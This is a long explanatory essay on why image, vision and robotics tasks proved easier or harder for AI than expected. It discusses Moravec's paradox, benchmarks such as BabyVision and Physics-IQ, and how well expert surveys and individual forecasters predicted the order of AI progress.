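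Image prompts that require knowledge often fail when the correct picture is unusual. GPT-4o made many mistakes when asked to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3:20, since watches in photographs nearly always show 10:10. The commenter who tried this then asked for code that would draw a diagram of the watch. The result was still wrong, but the hands were no longer at 10:10, and the accompanying text showed that the model was using the right time. Claude got the same diagram almost exactly right. At least some of these errors therefore arise in the drawing, after the model has interpreted the request correctly.

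Another commenter complained that image generators draw watermills beside a stream with no way for water to reach the wheel. This is a gap in knowledge of how things work, but plenty of people would make the same mistake, just as many adults can't draw a working bicycle from memory.

### Borrowed understanding or an easier task

Image generators may have gotten their understanding from language. Imagen's text encoder was trained without images, and changing only the numbers that represent the prompt fixed many of Stable Diffusion's mistakes. If so, Vitor was right that DALL-E 2 lacked something important, and his only mistake was about how soon language models would supply it.

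The other reading is that the task never needed general intelligence. T5's text encoder, which has 4.6 billion parameters, is not generally intelligent, but replacing CLIP with it was enough to make raters prefer the pictures in every DrawBench category. GPT-4o drew all five scenes in 2025, when there was still a lot of intellectual work that no machine could do. If the task is to draw scenes like those in the bet, the timing claim is false.

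The two readings are compatible, because the first is about where the ability came from and the second is about how much of it the task required. Working out that the lipstick belongs to the fox takes only a little understanding of language. The evidence for borrowing is good for following a description but weak for the look of the pictures, which meaningless text also improved.

Vitor could fairly reply that "truly solving" the problem meant more than five scenes. In that stronger sense the claim is right, because the reduction for text also works for images. A user can ask for a photograph of an exam paper with the correct answers filled in, or of a blackboard with a valid proof of an open conjecture. Generators can now letter a full page legibly, so the hard part is knowing what to write.

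## Why seeing and acting can be harder than writing

GPT-4o did well on standard questions about charts, but it often couldn't tell how many times two lines crossed. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision language models are blind* that it was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three possible answers. Pictures seemed easy for machines because people were thinking of tasks where any plausible detail will do. Writing may be easier than tasks that require a machine to see exactly what is there or to move something in the real world.

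### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults fairly easily at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s, and the pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. Earlier researchers had written programs that solved algebra problems and proved theorems, and many of them expected vision to follow soon, but it took decades longer.

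Moravec thought evolution was the reason. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels effortless because people are so good at it, which also makes human vision hard for engineers to match.

"Hard" here means hard for a machine to do as well as a person does. By this argument, machines should match people at writing before they match them at seeing, because language evolved much more recently than sight.

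Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, published by the research organization Epoch AI, points out that a skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain the pattern. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange data far faster than people. Erdil adds that natural selection must also have strongly favored improving the skill. Communicating well does an animal little good if the others around it communicate badly.

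Erdil also works out what evolution could have improved. Storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes. By Erdil's figure, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less, so it can't specify the strength of every connection. The genome can only specify the brain's general design, how the brain learns, and some instincts, and the rest has to come from a person's own experience.

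The brain's computation over a lifetime is comparable to that of a training run. If the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, it performs 10^23 to 10^25 in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is within that range. Erdil thinks the leading models now match or exceed the brain in computation and use far more data. Where people are still better, they must therefore have better ways of learning, and these should be best for old skills that were valuable to our ancestors.

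A skill should then resist automation if evolution has heavily optimized it and machines can't compensate by training on much more data. Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of research, software engineering, novel writing, music, digital art and much of high-level management early. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later, because it requires fine perception and dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs don't require much of either, so working in person is not itself the obstacle.

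Erdil suggests a rough way to estimate how much evolution has optimized a skill. If the best people are far better than the median person after equal practice, evolution probably hasn't optimized it much. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. When everyone does a task about equally well, this suggests that evolution has optimized the skill more, but people tend to conclude that the task is easy.

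Erdil calls this explanation speculative, but it clearly implies that writing should be easier for AI than physical work. Language evolved recently and text is plentiful, while movement is ancient and recordings of robots are scarce. Sight is harder to place because it is also ancient, but there are billions of pictures on the web.

### Text records what people have already worked out

*Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) notes that text and video are both abundant on the web and suit training by prediction. Video also holds information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. Yet by then language models had already changed how people work, while video generators were still used mostly for entertainment.

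Predicting video has so far not worked as well as predicting text. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and cofounder of the company Physical Intelligence, offered an explanation in a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. The essay starts from the idea that the brain may learn in much the same way as a language model, since next-token prediction is a simple method that produces many of the abilities of a mind, and scientists tend to trust simple theories that explain a lot. If so, predicting video should work at least as well as predicting text, because video is closer to what a child experiences.

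Levine suggests instead that language models copy human thought without learning as humans do. People observed the world, decided what mattered, reasoned about it and wrote down the results. A model that predicts their writing can pick up some of their concepts and reasoning without learning how to derive them from experience. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The model is like the prisoners in Plato's cave, who saw only shadows on the wall, because it has access only to what people wrote and not to the thinking behind it.

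When a glass is near the edge of a table, the sentence "Move that glass before the cat knocks it off" identifies the relevant objects, the likely cause of a fall and why the glass should be moved. A video of the same scene contains millions of pixel values, most of which record wood grain and light, and nothing in the video marks which ones matter.

Levine gave a similar example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Suppose you were trying to predict everything that a camera pointed out of the window will record. You could study how pedestrians behave in crowds, or how water and ice move in the clouds, and you could spend decades on the clouds without getting to the pedestrians. With text, the writer has already chosen what to describe. The measurements of image loss fit this explanation, since a caption accounted for only about 0.1 percent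 of the loss on a small picture.

The account would also explain why models are weak at things nobody bothers to describe, such as the exact route of one line through a tangle. But it only concerns where a model's abilities come from, and they may develop beyond that. A perfect predictor of text would need abilities that none of the text's writers had, and reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that nobody has written down.

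Levine still sees some use in video, and he expects robots to learn more from it once they have jobs to do, because a job determines what is worth noticing. Similarly, someone who watches sports for a year and then has to play tennis will have learned less than someone who knew from the start that they would play.

### How much data reaches a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text is too thin a source for general intelligence. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his figures. A large language model trains on about 10^14 bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerve at about one megabyte a second. That gives

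16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10^6 bytes per second ≈ 5.8 × 10^13 bytes,

which he rounds to 10^14. On this count, the child has taken in about as much data in four years as the model has from all its text.

The reading time is about right. At six bytes a word, 10^14 bytes is some 17 trillion words, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for nearly eight hours a day. The estimate of visual data is less certain. Finxter's *A 4-Year-Old Child Has Seen 50x More Information Than the Biggest LLMs!* quotes LeCun as saying the child has seen 50 times as much, so that version of the comparison must use quite different figures for visual data, text or both.

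A more serious problem is that the calculation measures how much data the nerve carries, and the child may learn nothing from much of it. By this measure, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 3.6 gigabytes. Text is redundant too, but much less so. Good models compress it to roughly one bit per character, an eighth of its original size, which would reduce the model's text to 12.5 terabytes. If one byte in a thousand that reaches the child's eyes is useful, the child gets 58 gigabytes of useful data, and the model's compressed text is more than 200 times larger. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the comparison can't show whether the child or the model gets more useful information.

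LeCun replies that learning depends on redundancy, because a learner can find structure only in data whose parts help to predict one another. That is true, but a learner still gets less information from a second hour of looking at a wall than from the first. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason without this visual data, though they may learn many of the same things about objects and space through touch and hearing.

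The word comparison is more reliable. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. The real number is probably ten to a hundred times smaller. The language model's 17 trillion words are about 160,000 times the 105 million maximum.

LeCun would say that the child gets the missing data through its eyes. Erdil counts the brain as receiving much less data than a model, and concludes that it must learn from data more efficiently. LeCun's explanation calls for training on more video, while Erdil's calls for better learning algorithms. LeCun's own plan needs some of both. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes an approach called JEPA, part of a billion-dollar bet on learning from the visual world. A model trained to predict every pixel of a video produces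 a blurry average, as early super-resolution programs did. JEPA instead learns an abstract description of the scene and predicts how that will change, so it can ignore details like the flutter of individual leaves. If this works, JEPA will learn from video the kind of abstract description that text already provides.

### Tests of elementary sight

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wrote seven tasks that need almost no knowledge and gave them to four leading models of 2024. The models averaged 58 percent on questions that people should always get right, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 78 percent. It was right 75 percent of the time when counting line crossings and 66 percent when counting overlapping circles. Scores ranged from 31 to 58 percent for counting the colored paths between two stations on a very simple subway map. Most models did much better when the researchers moved the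 shapes further apart. The models could recognize a circle or a letter, but they had trouble with shapes that touched or overlapped.

By January 2026, GPT-4.5 had passed five-minute Turing tests, but AI models were still far behind people on visual puzzles. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions modelled on puzzles from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The tasks include tracing a line through a tangle, counting blocks, matching an object to its shadow and finding the odd one out. Adults scored 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent and did worse than six-year-olds in a pilot study. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, no model scored above 20.5 percent at counting blocks in three dimensions, where people got everything right. On one line-tracing task, Gemini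 scored 83.3 percent and most other models scored zero.

The same models did well on college-level questions about images. Those questions can be a poor test of sight, because a model can sometimes work out the answer from the words alone. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model could answer 42.9 percent of one set of such questions without seeing the pictures.

Seven months later the scores were very different. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces the August 3 release notes for the largest model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives BabyVision scores for five models, with and without permission to write and run programs while answering. The last column gives scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about images.

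| Model | BabyVision | BabyVision with programs | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 90.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0 | 91.3 | 82.3 |

The best score without programs rose from 49.7 to 82.0, which cut the gap to adults from 44 points to 12. With programs, the best model was within three points of adults. Several of these companies have released stronger models since.

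Programs help so much because they turn a visual task into a writing task. A model that can't follow a line by looking can write code that enlarges the picture or follows the line pixel by pixel. Claude Fable 5 more than doubled its score this way. Skill at writing code can therefore make up for weak vision, at least when the picture is still and there is time to analyze it, but it is little help in catching a ball, which moves too fast for that kind of analysis.

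### What video models can predict

A video model has to keep objects consistent from one frame to the next, which might teach it how they behave. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this on Veo 3, Google's video generator. They gave the model a picture and a written instruction, and it made an eight-second video starting from that picture. Across 62 kinds of task, Veo 3 showed some ability at many things nobody had trained it for, including super-resolution, removing blur, finding the edges of objects and showing what floats or burns.

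In the maze test, Veo 3 had to generate a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green one. On five-by-five grids, it produced at least one correct video in ten attempts for 78 percent of the mazes. Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, scored 14 percent and often moved the circle through walls. But ten attempts is generous, since a model that solved each maze only one time in seven would score about the same as Veo 3.

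Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, with characters for the walls. It fell behind on nine-by-nine mazes and struggled when it had to read the maze from a picture. Wiedemer and colleagues think these results show an advantage of working through a visual problem step by step in pictures.

Veo 3 still did worse than specialized programs. It scored 0.77 at finding edges, even on the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for the best program built for that job. Its results also depended on how the instructions were worded. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best wording scored 40 to 64 percentage points higher than the worst. A language model rewrites users' instructions before they reach Veo, and that model may have solved some of the puzzles, including Sudoku. But the researchers checked that a language model alone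 couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

A generated video can look realistic and still differ from what would really happen. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues tested video models for this with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed real experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, and had the models continue the films. A score of 100 meant that a model's continuation matched the real footage as closely as two recordings of the same experiment match each other. The best model scored below 30. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made the most realistic-looking videos but had the lowest score, about 10.

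As with enlarged photographs, generated videos could look natural without being accurate. Progress was fast here too. By April 2025 a new model, MAGI-1, had scored 56 on Physics-IQ when given the opening seconds of each experiment.

### Robots

Seeing a maze in a picture is much easier than wiping a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence builds its robot controllers on a vision-language model, which can already recognize cups and sinks. A second module turns the model's output into continuous movement. When Patel interviewed Levine in 2025, the model had a few billion parameters and its memory covered only about the last second.

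The robot could fold laundry and try to clean a kitchen in a home it had never seen. It also did things nobody had planned. When it picked up two shirts by mistake, it put the extra one back in the bin, and when a shopping bag tipped over, it stood the bag up again. Levine links the robot's short memory to Moravec's paradox. People have to hold many things in mind to plan or do long calculations, but a practiced swimmer needs to remember little to take the next stroke.

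Longer chores were still hard for robots in 2025. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, research teams programmed a simulated robot to do 50 household tasks that required it to move around and use both hands. The winning program, based on Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, earned 26 percent of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. That result is a year old and comes from simulation, so it is only a rough guide to what robots can do now. Levine's median estimate for when a robot could run a household on its own was about 2030.

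### A deeper difficulty or a lack of effort

Much of the models' weakness at vision may come from how developers add image input to a language model. Usually an image encoder processes the picture first, often without knowing the question, so it could discard the detail the question is about. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether this happens in two small open models, using simple probes like the one that read the board from Othello-GPT. The probes counted line crossings and judged whether circles touched with at least 99.47 percent accuracy.

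The encoders had therefore kept the information, but the language models had failed to use it. The failure looks more like a poor connection between the encoders and the language models than a limit on what machines can see. But the probes covered only two of the seven tasks, and path tracing was not one of them.

Differences among current models also point to training effort as an explanation. Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max have nearly the same score on college-level image questions, yet without using programs they score 42.5 and 82.0 respectively on BabyVision. A deep obstacle to machine sight would presumably hold both back. By Qwen's own figures, its 27-billion-parameter model improved from 28.9 to 65.7 on BabyVision between versions 3.6 and 3.8, with no increase in size.

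Such a jump could mean that the model sees better, or that it has practiced this type of puzzle. Practice material exists, since Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 similar puzzles for training. Over the same two versions, Qwen's score on ERQA, a test of reasoning about scenes a robot might face, rose only from 62.5 to 65.5, so the improvement evidently did not carry over to all visual tasks. The speed of the gains is good evidence that developers can fix a visual weakness once they can measure it, but weaker evidence that they have fixed the models' vision in general.

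The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects more broadly that Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on and doesn't predict which problems will be hard. Most of the money has certainly gone to text. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li are working on world models, which learn to simulate an environment, but Quartz reports that these are still a small investment compared with language models.

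The objection is hardest to judge for robots, because lack of effort and lack of data occur together. Levine told Patel that his company's robot dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on text and images. Successive moments in the data are also very similar, so it holds less information than its size suggests. Companies can't download robot data on the scale that they downloaded the web.

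Self-driving cars had both money and data, and they still took more than a decade. Patel pointed out to Levine that Google began its project in 2009 and that such cars were only now in real use. Levine answered that machine perception was poor in 2009 and that no car then could have inferred what a "slippery floor" sign implied, which a vision-language model can now do. He also thinks household robots can learn more easily than cars, because a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and try again. If robots mainly lack data, they should improve quickly once people use them for simple jobs, since each job will produce more. If Erdil is right about the brain's ancient advantages, robots will also need better ways of learning from that data.

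## How well rankings of task difficulty predicted progress

In 2016, machine learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, and AI to write simple Python code by about 2024. By early 2023, AI could write the code, but robots still couldn't match the employee. Experts got the order of these two tasks wrong, so the belief that writing needs general intelligence and image enhancement doesn't may rest on equally poor judgment. Three large surveys and several individual forecasts are now old enough to check.

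### The three surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 352 of whom replied. The survey covered 32 tasks, but each researcher saw only a few, so between 24 and 52 people answered about each one.

The question was when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible before anyone has done it, so some outcomes are hard to judge.

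The standards for writing were fairly high. A school history essay had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and a novel or story had to be good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. A song had to be good enough for the US Top 40 and delivered as a finished audio file. The only task that involved making pictures was to watch a short video of a scene and then produce a realistic video of it from a very different angle. None of the 32 tasks involved drawing a picture from a description.

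Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the same questions to 738 researchers in 2022 and to 2,778 in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2023 survey received about 250 answers per task and added seven tasks, including wiring a house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

### The predicted order and the actual order

Levermore (2023) judged which of the tasks AI developers had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table lists 13 of the 32 tasks in the order the researchers predicted in 2016, with Levermore's judgments and what has happened since.

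| Predicted place | Task | Predicted year | What happened | Doubts about the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Reached by February 2023 | Few |
| 2 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 | Robots could fold laundry by 2025, but slowly |
| 3 | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals in 2019, but not from ordinary screen video |
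| 4 | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not reached by February 2023, but reached since | Depends on the languages and texts |
| 5 | Write simple Python code | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | Few |
| 6 | Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Not reached by February 2023 | "Any" is a strict standard |
| 7 | Write a high-scoring history essay | 2026 | Reached in 2023 | Levermore's verdict for February was no, and GPT-4 came out in March |
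| 8 | Produce a Top 40 song | 2027 | Unsettled | Hits also depend on promotion |
| 9 | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Reached by February 2023 | Levermore's label, "Generate video from a photograph", describes a different task |
| 10 | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Not reached by February 2023 | Few, since a race would settle it |
| 11 | Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | Unsettled | Sales also depend on the author's name |
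| 12 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Not reached by February 2023 | AI has since become much better at mathematics |
| 13 | Routinely produce publishable theorems | 2059 | Not reached by February 2023 | AI has since become much better at mathematics, but the machine must also think up the theorems |

### How good was the order?

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if AI has achieved the task and 0 if it hasn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 on the 32 tasks. Their score would have worsened to 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had divided all their times by 1.5, so they had judged the average pace about right.

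To test the predicted order, Levermore randomly shuffled the predicted dates among the tasks, and the score worsened to 0.31. This seems to show that the researchers knew which tasks AI would be able to do first, but Levermore tried only one shuffle. With the same scoring method, the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. The researchers had expected AI to be able to do about 9 of the 32 tasks by then. A forecaster who gave every task the same 9-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as they did.

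A more direct test pairs each of the 10 tasks that had arrived with each of the 22 that hadn't, making 220 pairs. The researchers' median answers gave the task that had arrived an earlier date than the other task in 105 pairs, a later date in 57, and the same date in 58. If ties count as half right, the median answers ordered 61 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

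Many tasks tied because the median answer for 15 of the 32 was exactly ten years. These included writing Python code, assembling Lego, producing a hit song and winning a 5-kilometer race. The median answers therefore don't rank nearly half the tasks against each other. These medians come only from researchers who gave a date for each probability, while the table of 13 tasks also includes researchers who gave a probability for each date.

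Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. The researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by the time of the scoring, but AI had not achieved four of them, which were three video games and folding laundry. AI had achieved six other tasks that the researchers had given less than an even chance. Four of these were writing tasks: Python code, answers to two kinds of difficult question, and explanations of a computer's moves in a game. The other two were transcribing speech and the new-angle video.

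These scores depend on some close calls. If a more generous judge counted the school essay and amateur translation as reached, the share of pairs the researchers ordered correctly would rise to 65 percent, but the Brier score for their dates would worsen to 0.26. The Brier score would worsen partly because Levermore's method rounds each forecast down to 10, 50 or 90 percent, so both tasks count as 10 percent forecasts.

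One person's forecasts for a single year did about as well, with a reported Brier score of 0.22 (Brundage, 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*). Brundage did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and did worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was "hot".

### How the dates moved

As AI improved, researchers moved some of their predicted dates earlier and others later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 participants, in which the dates for several near-term tasks had moved earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 dates for 18 tasks with those in the later surveys, 15 had moved later and only 3 earlier.

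Some of this delay may come from people repeating the same answer. If someone said "ten years" in both 2016 and 2022, their predicted date would move from 2026 to 2032, and they would appear more pessimistic even though they still thought the task was a decade away.

ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that period, the predicted dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. The predicted date for bestselling fiction moved much more, from about 2038 to about 2030, according to The Decoder. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, notes that the expected wait had fallen by more than half.

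| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel or story | 2049 | about 2038 | about 2030 |
| Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines able to take over every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The last two rows show how much the wording matters. In all three surveys, the researchers expected machines to be able to do every job more than sixty years after they could do every task. But a job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The form of the question also made a large difference. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for dates put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while people who were given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

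Some answers in the 2023 survey were already out of date. Its organizers kept every old task, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. The researchers who responded expected AI to write simple Python code and school essays sooner than it would do most other tasks, but they still placed both in the future, although language models were already doing them.

### Karpathy's photograph and the xkcd bird

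In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student in computer vision, wrote a blog post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI*. It discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. To see why people in the background are smiling, a viewer has to know what scales measure, that a foot adds weight, that the man can't see it, and that people worry about their weight. Karpathy thought computers were very far from this, and suspected they might need years of experience interacting with the world.

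By 2023, vision-language models trained mostly on pictures and text from the web could explain the joke. The photograph is famous, and people had explained it online many times, so this success is weak evidence of understanding. Karpathy was right that models would name objects well before they could explain a scene, but he was wrong about how long the second step would take and what it would require.

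A September 2014 comic from the webcomic xkcd contrasts an easy programming task with a hard one. A manager asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photograph was taken in a national park, which is easy because the phone records its location. The manager then asks for the app to check whether the photograph shows a bird, and the programmer asks for a research team and five years. A month after the comic appeared, the photo site Flickr put up a page that did both. Recognizing a bird was much harder than checking the location, but researchers had already done most of the work.

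### What Ng's table left out

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 showing what AI could do. Each row had an input and an output, such as a picture and whether it contained a face, or a loan application and whether the borrower would repay. Ng's rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon.

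*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) points out that Ng's table contains none of the abilities that seemed most important in 2025, including question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. This is slightly unfair to Ng, who was describing the products of the day. It is also unfair to forecasters in general, since a survey by Grace and colleagues in the same year as the table asked about question answering, programming and mathematics. But the survey also left out drawing pictures from descriptions, which became one of AI's best-known abilities six years later.

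Erdil gives two earlier examples of the same habit. In 2013 Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, argued that computers would do best at tasks where a programmer could write out the rules and clearly define success. Neural networks then learned many tasks whose rules nobody could write out. Economists later described AI as a way to make predictions cheaply. That description fitted the systems of the mid-2010s but was little help in predicting programs that write and draw.

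### Ricon's bets for 2026

In November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Jose Luis Ricon published *Images and Words: AI in 2026* on his blog, Nintil. He had tested GPT-3 and image generators extensively and thought people were expecting too much of them. To hold himself to account, he offered to bet up to $5,000 at even odds on each of four predictions about what AI would not do, and thought he had less than a 5 percent chance of losing any of them. He also forecast, more optimistically, that image generators would be able to render text properly by 2026.

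| Ricon's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Generators will put well-ordered text in images | Right |
| AI won't write a complex program of more than 10,000 lines from a 10–20 page specification | Wrong: Ricon canceled the bet in March 2025 |
| AI won't make a well-reviewed feature film from a prompt, with only light editing | Apparently right at the start of 2026 |
| AI won't do most of the design of a serious engineering project before 2026 | Apparently right, though partly automated projects leave room for argument |
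| Language models won't write a significant share of the interesting posts and news people read in 2026 | Unsettled, because few writers say how much help they had |

Ricon canceled the software bet because he thought a coding agent such as Claude Code could already write such a program or would soon be able to. In 2022 he had tried about six times to get OpenAI's Codex to write a playable version of the card game Set, without success. Prediction markets had put the chance of such software by 2026 at about 30 percent, which he thought was much too high.

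Ricon's case against the film rested partly on a calculation. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames. If errors in each frame were independent, each frame would need a more than 99.9999 percent chance of being right for the film to have a 90 percent chance of being flawless. Ricon acknowledged that frames aren't independent and that a film could survive a few bad ones. A coding agent can also run its program, read the error messages and correct the mistakes, which makes a 10,000-line program far more feasible than the same kind of calculation would suggest. Checking whether a film's story and characters are coherent is much harder to automate.

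Ricon was also too pessimistic about composition. He saw that the textures in generated pictures were improving quickly while composition was not, and expected both trends to continue. Less than three years later, GPT-4o met the terms of the bet between Alexander and Vitor. Ricon wrote that he could have used the same facts to argue for the opposite conclusions, and wondered whether his forecasts were "all vibes".

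### Wrong order, wrong date or not on the list

A forecaster can put tasks in the wrong order, get the order right but the dates wrong, or fail to think of a task. The forecasts discussed here include eleven clear mistakes.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Laundry before Python code (2016 survey); tasks with explicit rules before the rest (Frey and Osborne) | 2 |
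| Right order, wrong date | Karpathy's photograph; the xkcd bird; the school essay (2016 survey); Ricon's software bet; a score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, that forecasters expected in 2025 and models reached in 2022; Alexander's first guess that image generators would win his bet within months | 6 |
| Not on the list | Question answering, programming and the other abilities missing from Ng's table; drawing from descriptions (2016 survey); writing and drawing programs (the "prediction machine" view) | 3 |

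These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, so the counts can't show how common each mistake is. Wrong dates are also the easiest to spot. A single wrong ordering in a survey can involve dozens of pairs of tasks, and tasks that nobody listed are hard to count.

Five of the six wrong dates were too late, and Alexander's was too early. But the surveys don't show that people always underestimate AI. Levermore's scores got worse whether the dates moved earlier or later. The researchers were too pessimistic about text and too optimistic about robots and games, and the two errors roughly canceled.

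### Judging a task by how a person would do it

People usually judge a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for them. Ng's rule explicitly measures it in seconds of human thought. Ricon used a similar rule, that AI would keep struggling with tasks people can't do or plan immediately. By this measure, proving a research theorem, which may take a mathematician months, is about as hard as a task can be, while folding a shirt takes no thought. The researchers predicted that AI would manage these two tasks 37 years apart.

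The rule fails when a machine has another way to do the task. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the example of chess, which programs won by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Chess had seemed to require general thinking ability because, when computers were new, only people could play it, and they played by thinking. The essay similarly attributes GPT-4's high score on a college-level biology exam to shallow reasoning combined with far more knowledge than any student has.

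The rule also fails in the other direction, when people do something difficult without noticing. This is Moravec's paradox, and forecasts in the later surveys were more consistent with it. Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers shifted to later dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but to an earlier date for automating their own job.

### What driving turned out to involve

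People also misjudge difficulty because they often don't know what a task involves until a machine can do the easy part. Second Thoughts uses self-driving cars as its main example. In 2007, driverless cars did well in a race through a mock city, and many people thought the problem was nearly solved. Sixteen years later, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but companies were still moving cautiously and several had given up.

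The remaining problems became visible only as earlier ones were solved. A car that can't stay in its lane doesn't get far enough to encounter a plastic bag blowing across the road. Once it can handle bags, it drives enough miles to encounter fire hoses and police officers directing traffic. Nobody seems to have predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or that one would drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete.

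An early demonstration is a poor guide because it is too short to include most of the rare problems. Suppose one type of problem occurs once in 10,000 miles. A 100-mile demonstration has about a 1 percent chance of including it, but a fleet that drives a million miles will encounter it about a hundred times. If there are a thousand equally rare types, a car will encounter one every ten miles on average. An engineer watching the demonstration would see perhaps ten of the thousand and could easily think there were few others.

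Second Thoughts applied this to general AI in 2023 and expected it to take decades, partly because language models were succeeding only at short, self-contained tasks, the kind a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job. That has changed quickly, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Second Thoughts had warned of such surprises, saying that particular tasks might be solved earlier than expected because they don't need general intelligence.

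Writing has rare difficulties too, including the contradictions that readers of GPT-2 missed, but they don't usually delay success at a writing task. A history essay with one weak paragraph can still get a high grade, whereas a car that handles 95 percent of situations still needs an alert driver, as Ricon pointed out. In the 2016 survey, an essay only had to satisfy a teacher, while robots had to assemble any Lego set or beat the fastest runners, so the order in which the tasks would be achieved depended partly on the standards the survey set for each.

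## What a forecaster can infer from success at one task

When GPT-2 began to write passable news stories, anyone who thought that writing required general intelligence had to reconsider something. That belief is part of a short argument:

- Generating text requires general intelligence.
- Machines now generate text.
- Therefore, machines now have general intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But someone who saw GPT-2 fail to count trophies would reject the conclusion and infer that generating text doesn't require general intelligence, since a machine without it can generate text. Which inference a forecaster should draw depends on whether they have better grounds for believing that generating text requires general intelligence or for doubting that the machine has it.

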